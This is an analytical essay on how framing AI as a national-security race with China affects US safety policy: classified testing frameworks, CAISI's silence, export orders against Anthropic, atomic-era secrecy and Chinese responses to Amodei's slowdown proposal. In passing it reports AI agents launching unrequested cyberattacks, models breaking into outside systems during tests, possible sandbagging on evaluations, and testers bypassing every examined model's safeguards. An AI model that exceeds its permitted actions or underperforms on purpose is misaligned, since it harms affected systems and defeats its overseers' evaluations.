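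Neither experiment tests the critics' claim directly, and a limited search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that does. A direct test would show people the same safety bill with different arguments for it. Some would read that it protects America from China, others that it protects everyone from dangerous AI, and half of each group would then read that the bill would slow American companies. If this warning reduced support more among those who had read the China argument, that would be good evidence that the framing makes safety rules easier to attack. Congressional staff would be better subjects than the general public, since they help decide which bills advance.

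### What safety advocates added

Samm Sacks, a China scholar, told Transformer that Washington has an open secret: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." If so, the argument should help safety measures as well as their opponents, and security arguments have sometimes helped them. Biden's order used a Korean War defense law to make developers report their test results. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened by declaring a race for global dominance, but it also recommended testing frontier models for cyber and biological dangers and screening customers who order synthetic DNA. It supported research into how AI models work internally, partly because the military can't rely on systems that nobody understands. In June 2026 the government made Anthropic temporarily withdraw its most advanced models, and in September Trump boasted that he had stopped the company "from doing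 bad, or potentially bad" things.

Most of these measures guard against misuse or make AI more reliable for the government, and none slows frontier development in general. Security arguments have also attracted funding, though not necessarily for safety. The Defense Department's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while contractors such as Palantir and Scale AI warned about China.

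Safety advocates did make losing to China sound much worse. In 2018, companies mostly warned about losing business and technological leadership. Later, some people who worried about catastrophic AI, including Amodei and Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued that the first country to build AGI might gain lasting dominance. But the main effect of this argument on policy was to support export controls, which Nvidia opposed. Transformer reports that the idea influenced Biden's officials, and it traces the 2022 chip controls partly to people with a background in existential risk research.

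The officials who have done most to loosen AI rules don't seem to have taken their reasons from safety advocates. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and Trump called AI takeover a hoax. Industry had made a simpler argument against regulation years earlier. Safety advocates therefore probably added little to the case against regulation, though finding that legislators cited them when voting against a safety rule would weaken that conclusion.

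The framing more likely hurt safety advocates by making their later proposals harder to defend. In July 2023, Amodei asked senators for testing and auditing, but also told them that pausing American AI development would "hand over its power" to adversaries. When he called for slower development three years later, Trump replied with much the same argument.

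## How security framing restricts who may know

In September 2026, President Trump wrote that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president. His administration had already finished a framework for testing the most powerful models before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that month that the public couldn't read it. Critics of national-security framing predict this kind of secrecy and worry that it harms safety, because outside researchers can't check tests they haven't seen or learn from accidents that aren't disclosed to them.

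### Five ways to limit information

American officials can limit what people learn about AI by several legal routes:

| Route | What stays hidden | From whom | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Information the government owns, produces or controls | Anyone without a clearance and a work-related need | Executive Order 13526 (2009) |
| Security clearances | Classified facts, and the jobs that depend on them | People who fail the background check, and most non-citizens | Executive Order 12968 (1995) |
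| Export controls on know-how | Unpublished technical knowledge, possibly including model weights | Foreign nationals, even inside the United States | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 |
| Closed evaluations | Test methods, thresholds and results | The public, outside researchers and other companies | The June 2026 executive order, and nondisclosure terms with developers |
| Redacted or withheld records | Passages or whole documents | Anyone who asks for them | Exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act |

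Officials can classify a test that the National Security Agency (NSA) designs, but they generally can't classify research that a company funds itself. To restrict that research, they have to rely on export controls, which they used against Anthropic on June 12, 2026. The Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company couldn't reliably sort users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone until the government lifted the order on June 30.

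*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says the order probably relied on the deemed-export rule, under which explaining a controlled technology to a foreigner in California counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Rozenshtein warns that controls on model weights could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government. CEPA, a think tank, argued that the order also hurt people who defend computer networks. Export controls generally don't cover published research, so a lab can send a published safety method anywhere but may need a license to discuss an unpublished one with a foreign colleague.

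### What atomic secrecy did to scientists' influence

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told workers only what they needed for their own tasks. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the people purifying uranium didn't know what it was for, and army officers assumed the plant would never hold enough to be dangerous. The officers didn't know that water slows neutrons, or that slow neutrons can start a chain reaction in a much smaller amount of uranium. The physicist Emilio Segrè noticed the danger on a visit from the Los Alamos laboratory, which sent Richard Feynman to explain it. Feynman later recalled that the officers relented when he gave them an answer prepared by Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director: Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the plant's staff knew how it worked.

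Scientists had less success when they questioned the use of the bomb. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and dozens of colleagues in Chicago petitioned Truman not to use it on Japan without first publishing surrender terms and giving Japan a chance to accept them. They sent the petition through official channels, and Truman probably never saw it. After Hiroshima the army classified the petition, which stopped Szilard from publishing it.

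After the war, scientists lobbied successfully for civilian control of atomic energy. But while Congress was working on the bill, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and the section titled "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information". The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called restricted data, which covered nearly everything about making atomic weapons, producing their fuel or using that fuel for power. This information was secret from the moment anyone thought of it until the new Atomic Energy Commission chose to release it. The FBI had to investigate people before they could have access, and anyone who passed the information on intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

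Under the Act, a scientist's influence depended on having a clearance. A committee of cleared scientists led by Oppenheimer advised the commission, and in October 1949 it opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Its reasons were secret, so the public could not consider them before Truman approved the program three months later. That spring the commission had 3,000 copies of *Scientific American* burned because of an article about the bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. In 1954 the commission revoked Oppenheimer's clearance after hearings that examined his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, among other things. He could still speak in public, but he could no longer see the classified information he needed to give useful advice.

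No American law classifies AI research as soon as it is produced, and most of the expertise is in private companies. But researchers increasingly need official approval to examine unreleased models, as physicists in 1950 needed it to see secret research.

### What the two institutes publish

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. An ORF Middle East commentary on the change describes AI safety as preventing unintended harm from systems that may be working as designed, and AI security as protecting systems from outside threats. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute would not be "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". The institute kept publishing, however, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models and said testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they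 examined. The report mostly described trends, did not grade named models, and left out the prompts that had worked.

In late 2024, the American AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart jointly published tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that when the name changed, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a "guise" for censorship and regulation. CAISI's best-known report since then is about the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Anthropic cites the report's jailbreaking figures against Chinese labs. If an institute reports mainly on a rival's flaws, readers may misjudge where the danger lies, even if every figure is correct.

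CAISI stopped publishing in June 2026. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report from unnamed sources that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on models while they carried out Trump's June 2 executive order. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, questioned the reported instruction in a letter to two White House officials (Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*). In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the center was still not publishing its research, had no permanent leader and was informally reporting to a White House office. It had also changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

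The institutes' new names explain little about whether they published. The British institute kept publishing after it put "security" in its name. The American institute published for a year under its new name, then stopped when the White House gave security agencies a leading role in testing.

### The unpublished framework

The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, requires agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", and officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria for sorting systems by risk are public.

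The order does not require secrecy for the rest of the framework, which sets the terms for giving the government early access to developers' models. But in August Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details, so other companies, researchers and allied governments would have to guess at them. Fortune (2026) found that much of the industry didn't know which models the framework covered or which "trusted partners" would get early access. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The secrecy therefore prevented independent critics from examining rules that the largest companies subject to them had already seen.

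Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued for it on September 1 (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that the June order classifies only the benchmark, and that the framework appears to be unclassified because officials disclosed it to private companies. The second argument is weaker, since the government can share classified material with company staff who have clearances. By mid-September the government had produced 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

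The two sides reached an agreement that month. Even so, on October 30 the government declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists the 60 pages it withheld and its reasons:

- The framework itself runs to seven pages. The government cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the exemption for internal deliberations and privileged advice.
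- Another 28 records, mostly emails to AI labs, identify trusted partners. The government cited national security, the 2015 law and commercial confidentiality, because the names came from confidential customer lists.
- A seven-page draft executive order discusses legal authority. For this one the government cited only the exemption for deliberations and privileged advice.

Officials cite national security as a reason for withholding 29 of the 30 records, but never as the only reason. Companies would want their customer lists kept private even if AI posed no danger. There may also be a political motive, since a president who denounces AI regulation has reason to hide how much his own administration regulates AI. The refusal shows that officials use security to justify withholding safety rules, but not that they would have published the rules without that justification.

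### Who decides what is safe enough

Secrecy can also hide how much danger officials have decided to accept. In engineering, a risk threshold is the level of danger above which someone must act. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) traces modern thresholds to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. Starr thought experts should estimate how likely a harm is and a democratic society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers use similar limits for individual systems. At the strictest of four common safety levels, a system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

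Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have borrowed terms from safety engineering without the numbers that go with them. A traditional safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. AI companies have applied the term to broad claims, such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a failure rate or a setting. Talk of a race with China is then used to justify accepting such claims, and the armed forces may adopt systems that would fail their own standards. Because military and civilian engineers borrow each other's standards, the weaker tests could spread to policing and energy. Khlaaf and Myers West want the armed forces to keep their established standards, which they don't blame for the problem. They add that secrecy makes it worse, because companies hide how they develop their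 models and the military hides how it uses them.

Their argument is mostly conceptual and doesn't compare accident rates under the old and new methods. Failure rates are easier to estimate for a valve than for a model that a determined attacker is trying to misuse, so AI needs some new kinds of test. Starr's career also counts against any simple link between rivalry and lax standards, because demanding nuclear standards developed during the Cold War. But Starr published his reasoning, so other people could dispute it, which they can't do with a threshold the NSA keeps secret.

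### Good reasons for secrecy

Keeping some information secret does make AI safer. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run a copy without its safeguards, and the developer has no way to recall it. A detailed account of how a model helped testers design a pathogen could help a terrorist do the same. Biologists faced this problem in 2011, when an American advisory board asked two journals to leave the methods out of papers on making bird flu spread between mammals. The board changed its mind the following March, and the journals published both papers in full. Even specialists can disagree about whether a particular detail is more useful to defenders or attackers.

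Secrecy also keeps developers from training their models to pass a particular test, or to fail one on purpose. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but sees "no good reason to hide how the program works" (The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026)).

Companies may also be more candid if their reports stay confidential. GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software flaws announced in July 2026, relies on the 2015 law to shield companies from liability and disclosure when they share information. Protect Democracy quotes an official saying that without those protections the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". Confidential reports can still produce public lessons. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes their names and publishes what happened. A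 similar system for AI could hide which company had a dangerous flaw until the flaw was fixed, and then share how to avoid it with every developer.

### Which secrecy has grown

The American government has become more secretive about what models can do and now classifies its cyber benchmark, but companies still advertise their models' abilities at every release. The change is clearer in safety testing. CAISI has stopped publishing test reports, and the rules for testing before release are secret. Officials have formally cited security only for withholding the rules. The trend dates mainly from June 2026 and is American, since Britain's institute still publishes.

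There is less evidence about accidents. The Medicare breach in Australia stayed hidden at least partly because OpenAI hadn't noticed it. Nothing in that case suggests that officials classified the breach, though outsiders might not find out if they had.

This supports the critics' claim that treating AI as a security matter reduces what outsiders know about safety. It is weaker evidence about framing that centers on China, because the June order refers to theft by "adversaries" without naming any country.

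Secrecy about capabilities has an uncertain effect on a race. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, it makes a highly decisive race safer, but Sarah Kreps fears that it leaves rivals unsure of each other's capabilities. There is less reason to hide safety methods, since a Chinese lab that copied a good American test would be less likely to cause an accident that harmed Americans. But a single report can reveal both how a test works and what a model can do, and officials who think mainly about the rival will tend to withhold it, even if developers in both countries could have used it to prevent an accident.

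## How Beijing reads the American framing

If the United States stops selling advanced chips to China because it fears Chinese weapons, China has a reason to build its own chip industry, and Americans may then see that industry as proof that they were right to worry. This is the security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz named in 1950. It arises because a government can't be sure what a rival intends, and it can leave both sides less safe even if neither wants a conflict.

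Robert Jervis, another political scientist, argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is most severe when attack is easier than defense and nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI seems to meet at least the second condition. A model that finds flaws in a country's own software can also find them in a rival's, and a satellite photograph of a data center doesn't show which the model is doing.

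### Spirals and failures of deterrence

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis compared two explanations of how rivals come into conflict. In the spiral model, both sides are mainly afraid. Each knows its own intentions are defensive, assumes the other side knows this too, and so takes the other's preparations as a sign of aggression. Many historians have described the years before the First World War this way. In the deterrence model, one side does want to expand, and it attacks because the other looks too weak or hesitant to stop it, as Britain and France looked to Hitler in 1938.

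The two models imply opposite policies, because threats may restrain an aggressor but make a frightened rival more dangerous, while concessions may calm a frightened rival but encourage an aggressor. Jervis didn't think either model fitted every case, so a government has to judge what its rival wants, which is very hard.

Suppose Washington says that AI can be made safe only if America stays ahead. According to the spiral model, Chinese leaders would see the safety argument as an excuse to hold China back. They would spend more on catching up and become warier of talks, but convincing reassurance would make them relax. According to the deterrence model, they would want to lead in AI whatever Washington said. They would use an American pause to catch up, and would negotiate seriously only if they thought they couldn't win. Anthropic's case for negotiating from a large lead follows the deterrence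 model.

Both models predict angry statements from Beijing and more Chinese spending after each American restriction. China's actions before the restrictions began, and its responses when Washington relaxes them, are more useful for telling the models apart.

### Amodei's proposal

In January 2026 Dario Amodei still thought that slowing AI was impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*). By September 12, twelve days before Trump and Xi were due to meet, he had changed his mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said this was because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because a swarm of OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposed having outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, setting common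 limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

In the essay, Amodei also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to act against smuggling and Chinese companies' remote use of data centers abroad. These requests follow from how he thinks a slowdown would work. Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?* that under the proposal, democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over Chinese projects. A lead of six to nine months would allow six to nine months of extra caution, and chip controls that widened the lead would allow more. Amodei therefore sees the controls as a safety measure, but a Chinese lab would see those months as time lost to its competitors. If Beijing responded to the controls by catching up, American companies could not slow down at all under the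 plan.

Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world", partly because China could use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies militarily. He also wrote that pacing AI globally would require China's cooperation. Bauschard objects that Amodei's essay doesn't explain how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticizes an earlier Amodei essay for ignoring the security dilemma.

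### What the Chinese replies rejected

On September 14, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered a question about the essay. In the official English version, Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), "fear-mongering" could mean warnings about AI or warnings about China. The Chinese text is clearer. Yicai's *外交部：散播各种威胁叙事 只会干扰人工智能全球治理进程* (2026) reports that the question concerned American companies' claims that Chinese AI threatened the United States, and that Guo criticized the spreading of "threat narratives" (威胁叙事), so he was most likely objecting to the description of China. He said that AI mattered to all of humanity and that everyone should develop it openly. In the remarks Xinhua carried, he did not mention chips or the slowdown, or deny that AI was dangerous.

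The Global Times, a tabloid that belongs to the Communist Party's main newspaper group, was much harsher. Its editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to hold back Chinese AI and exclude China from global governance. But the editors accepted that AI could be dangerous and used this to argue for including China. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) quotes their warning that shutting China out would increase the "risks of loss of control".

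Chinese experts mostly attacked the way Amodei's plan combines cooperation with containment. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports the reactions of three experts the Global Times interviewed. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, complained that Amodei admitted to needing China's help while openly trying to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher, argued, much as securitization theorists would, that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilization, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

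In a Global Times article by Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Xin Qiang of Fudan University argued that Washington's concern with containing China was pushing safety aside. The article treated the danger from AI as real and cited Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into outside systems four times during tests.

Two days later, the newspaper's experts were more dismissive. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) quotes the trade researcher Li Yong, who called the talk of runaway AI "a packaged narrative" that protected investors. Li came closest to rejecting the risk itself, though even he mainly questioned the companies' motives. The analyst Ma Jihua predicted that no company would really slow down. On September 18, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown*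 (2026) again acknowledged "legitimate safety concerns" while accusing American executives of protecting their market position.

Reports differ on what the commerce ministry was responding to. Stan writes that the ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony". But ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) describes the ministry as replying to American security agencies, which had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation a few days before the essay appeared.

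Because the Party controls these outlets, their articles are evidence of what it wants people to hear, but they can't show what Chinese leaders believe. A government that planned to win the race regardless of the consequences might also praise cooperation and condemn chip controls, since it would gain from both. Still, the Party could have dismissed AI risk as an American invention, and it mostly didn't. The minister of state security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI risks. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a defense conference in Beijing on September 15 that the two countries needed more dialogue on AI, according to ABC News.

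Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society expressed the main Chinese objection by asking what cooperation would look like if the United States wants China's help with frontier safety while denying it computing power. The two governments could report serious accidents to each other or compare ways of testing models without trading any chips. The superpowers signed arms control treaties during the Cold War even though Western countries kept up a technology embargo against the Soviet Union throughout. But an agreement to slow down would be harder, because China would be accepting a limit while the United States tried to increase its lead.

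### Distrust among Chinese researchers

On September 13, DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu published a blog post that went viral in China. Zhang (2026) translates parts of it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu compared Anthropic having sole control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, and gave this as a reason for working at DeepSeek. Many Americans use similar reasoning about the Chinese Communist Party to justify a race. In the race models, Liu's attitude would count as high enmity.

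Zhang says the online response was overwhelmingly supportive. Chinese AI researchers used to think that they and their American counterparts shared ideals and business sense, but some now conclude that the Americans are motivated by hostility to China. Political analysts in Beijing look for American motives in company accounts and opinion polls. Zhang thinks these analysts often miss how sincerely people like Amodei believe what they write. At a conference in Seoul, Zhang explained Amodei's reasoning about democracy and AI to a Chinese acquaintance, who found it almost too simple to be true.

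This misunderstanding is much like the one in Jervis's spiral model, in which each side thinks its own good intentions are obvious. The reactions of Liu and the commenters are also some of the best evidence that the words themselves have an effect, since they were responding to Amodei's views. But their employers had also spent four years under chip controls, and viral posts overrepresent angry people. Liu's main reason for continuing to work was that other companies would build the same models anyway, which would be true even without a rivalry between countries.

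### What China did after each restriction

China's national ambitions in AI are older than the American framing. Its 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 came out a year before Congress created the National Security Commission on AI and five years before the main chip controls. But American actions other than arguments about AI safety had already affected Chinese thinking. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from supplying processors for several Chinese supercomputers, and in 2016 a Google DeepMind program beat one of the world's best Go players, which made a deep impression in China.

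| Date | American step | Chinese step |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | The National Security Commission on AI urges staying two generations ahead of China in chips | Ten days later, the legislature approves a five-year plan that lists AI first among frontier technologies |
| October 2022 | The Commerce Department restricts advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Beijing complains to the World Trade Organization in December. In 2023 it bars Micron's chips from critical infrastructure and requires export licenses for gallium and germanium |
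| October 2023 | The department extends the limits to chips that Nvidia had redesigned for China | Three days later, Beijing announces export licenses for graphite |
| December 2024 | The department restricts high-bandwidth memory and blacklists 140 more organizations | The next day, Beijing bans sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. A week later it opens an antitrust case against Nvidia |
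| September 2025 | The department extends its blacklist to companies that listed firms own by half or more | Ten days later, Beijing announces broad export controls on rare earths |
| November 2026 | The department requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies | Too recent to judge |

Several of the Chinese measures came within days of the American ones and affected materials that American industry needs. China was clearly retaliating against concrete restrictions. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, each government suspended its latest controls for a year. Supporters of the spiral model can treat the suspensions as mutual reassurance, while supporters of the deterrence model can say Beijing learned that pressure works.

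The controls' effect on the pace of the AI race is harder to measure than China's trade retaliation. The controls gave Chinese companies that had preferred Nvidia's chips a reason to help Huawei improve its own. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. The controls have therefore made China try harder while reducing what it can achieve. Timing also makes their effect hard to isolate, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the October 2022 controls, and Chinese companies would have rushed to match it whatever Washington had done about chips.

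Two cases in which Washington relaxed its controls are a better test. In April 2025 it blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and in July it let them resume. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks and discouraged companies from buying the chip. Trump later approved sales of the more powerful H200, with the US government taking 25 percent, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over ‘crazy’ decision* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reports that Amodei compared the decision to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials initially told agents not to bring H200s in, though Beijing later approved some purchases.

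China's reluctance to accept the chips suggests that self-reliance had become a goal in itself. A simple spiral model would have predicted that China would welcome them and worry less about making its own. Fear could still explain the reluctance, because a government that has lost its supply once has reason to expect to lose it again. In that case, the controls may have created a Chinese effort that will continue even if they are lifted.

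### Responses to words alone

The clearest Chinese reaction to American rhetoric came while Washington was loosening a restriction, so new controls can't explain it. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the United States wasn't selling China even its third-best chips, and that it wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported the next month that Chinese officials had found this insulting, and that it had helped turn them against the H20 chip. However, Beijing already had reasons to protect Huawei, and Lutnick was talking about commercial dependence rather than AI safety.

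In other cases China responded mostly with words. The five-year plan approved in March 2021 can't have been a response to the commission's final report, because officials had been drafting the plan for months. CGTN's *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026) reports that when Washington accused China over the intellectual property of American AI labs in April 2026, the foreign ministry called the claims "utterly groundless" and complained of technological coercion. Amodei's essay provoked statements and editorials, but Xi still went to Washington that month, and the two leaders agreed to use their AI dialogue channels.

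This is evidence against the idea that hostile language quickly ends cooperation, but it is limited because Amodei doesn't speak for the US government and Trump had rejected a slowdown. Beijing has not yet faced an American president who adopted Amodei's whole plan. Hostile language could also reduce support outside China for cooperation. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's letter, cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more resistant to working with it against a common threat.

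American arguments about AI may have had a larger effect by leading to chip restrictions. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the chip controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can control AI by controlling computing power. AI safety researchers did much to develop that idea. Yet the Commerce Department justified the 2022 controls mainly by China's military modernization, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses, and the 2015 ban on Intel's processors was based on concerns about nuclear weapons research. Without any theory about AGI, Washington would probably still have restricted some chips, but it would have been less likely to restrict them for nearly every commercial data center in China.

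The rule on remote access shows how hard it is to assign responsibility. Amodei asked for action in September 2026, and a rule was in force by November 19, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. But the House of Representatives had passed a bill on the same subject in September 2024.

### Other causes of the race

American AI companies would be competing even if China had no AI industry. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes them as racing for market share and investors' money, and notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public when its chief executive called for a slowdown. Some companies gain from presenting this competition as a national one. According to Transformer, Alexandr Wang, then head of the military contractor Scale AI, attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day used a full-page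 newspaper advertisement to tell Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

Military planning also began early. In 2014 the Pentagon announced a strategy to preserve its advantage over China and Russia by relying heavily on autonomous systems. In October 2017 Xi told a Party congress to speed up the development of "intelligent" military technology. Regardless of what anyone said about safety, officers in both countries had reason to want AI because the other side was getting it.

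China's ambitions, military competition and commercial rivalry all predate the framing, and any one of them could have started a race, so the framing reflects the race more than it causes it. But it probably intensifies the race somewhat, by helping to justify chip controls and by convincing Chinese researchers that American safety proposals are insincere. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an article by Edemilson Paraná in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, describes the resulting cycle, in which American restrictions encourage Chinese self-reliance and Chinese progress then persuades Washington that it needs stronger restrictions. Events since 2022 support this account of the restrictions better than they support the article's other claim, that talk of a race brings one about.

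Washington could try to find out which of Jervis's models fits China. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) proposes that the United States pause AI research early, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. The pause would be more convincing than a speech because the United States would give up part of its lead. Giving up that lead would be a serious mistake if the deterrence model were right. In the November essay Lifland was replying to, Amodei rejected a pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

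## AI safety in China's national security doctrine

China's government treats nearly every field of policy, including AI, as a matter of national security. It still has many AI safety rules, which suggests that security framing does not always crowd them out. But the binding rules deal mostly with political content, and the guidance on more extreme dangers is voluntary.

### A doctrine with room for everything

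In November 2013 the Communist Party announced a Central National Security Commission to coordinate the armed forces, police, intelligence services and civilian ministries under Xi Jinping. At its first meeting, on April 15, 2014, Xi introduced the holistic national security concept, which treats many policy fields as parts of national security under Party leadership. He named eleven fields: political, territorial, military, economic, cultural, societal, technological, information, ecological, resource and nuclear security. Official teaching materials have since added fields such as outer space, the deep sea, data and AI, bringing the total to about twenty.

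Some fields of security matter more than others in the doctrine. Xi describes the people's security as the doctrine's purpose and political security as its foundation. Political security mainly means keeping the Party in power, so an official who has to choose between political security and another field knows to put political security first.

Xi also called development the foundation of security and security the condition for development. Officials can use this pairing to argue for or against almost any rule. A ministry that wants factories to adopt AI quickly can say that a backward country is never secure, and a regulator can answer that a serious accident would set the industry back. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, took the regulator's side in a January 2026 report, arguing that the "flywheel" of AI development needs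 a safety core for growth to last.

The Copenhagen School holds that calling something a security issue lifts it out of ordinary politics. The label can't have that effect in China when it is applied to twenty fields. A Chinese official who calls AI a security matter may only be deciding which office will handle it, which is closer to the daily routines that the Paris School describes.

### How AI entered the doctrine

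The Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so leaders, regularly meets to hear an expert lecture and a speech from Xi. In October 2018 the subject was AI. Xi called it a strategic technology and told officials to keep it "safe, reliable and controllable", a phrase that still appears in Chinese documents. In May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the National Security Commission called for better security governance of AI.

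China then added AI to its ordinary systems for preventing disasters. In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee promised a system for supervising AI safety, in a passage that also dealt with food, medicines and biological hazards. In February 2025 the government included AI in its revised national emergency plan, which also covers earthquakes and epidemics.

When the Politburo took up AI again in April 2025, Xi said that the technology brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and asked for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In the same speech he told officials to concentrate the nation's resources on advanced chips and basic software. He evidently saw catching up with the United States and preventing accidents as parts of one policy. The three systems reappear, in the same order, in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260,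 the national cybersecurity standards committee, works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator. Through such a committee, a leader's phrase can eventually reach companies as a standard.

Chinese law has moved more slowly. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on January 1, 2026, added the law's first article on AI. The article provides for state support for research, training data and computing power, as well as ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it gives developers no specific duties. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that officials have since announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI.

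### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". It appears in the ordinary terms for food safety, workplace safety and national security, and readers can usually tell from context which is meant. In writing about AI, the context often leaves both meanings open. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, therefore translates the word as "safety/security". When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, the change was awkward to report in Chinese because both names are usually translated the same way.

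TC260's own English translations use both "safety" and "security". The *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) has "safety" in its title and refers to "safety and security risks" in the text. The dangers it lists include biased training data, stolen algorithms, AI-designed weapons, threats to "ideological security", and foreign countries using export restrictions to cut off chips and software. These are all *anquan* risks in Chinese, though an American reader would probably file them separately under engineering, espionage, terrorism, censorship and trade policy.

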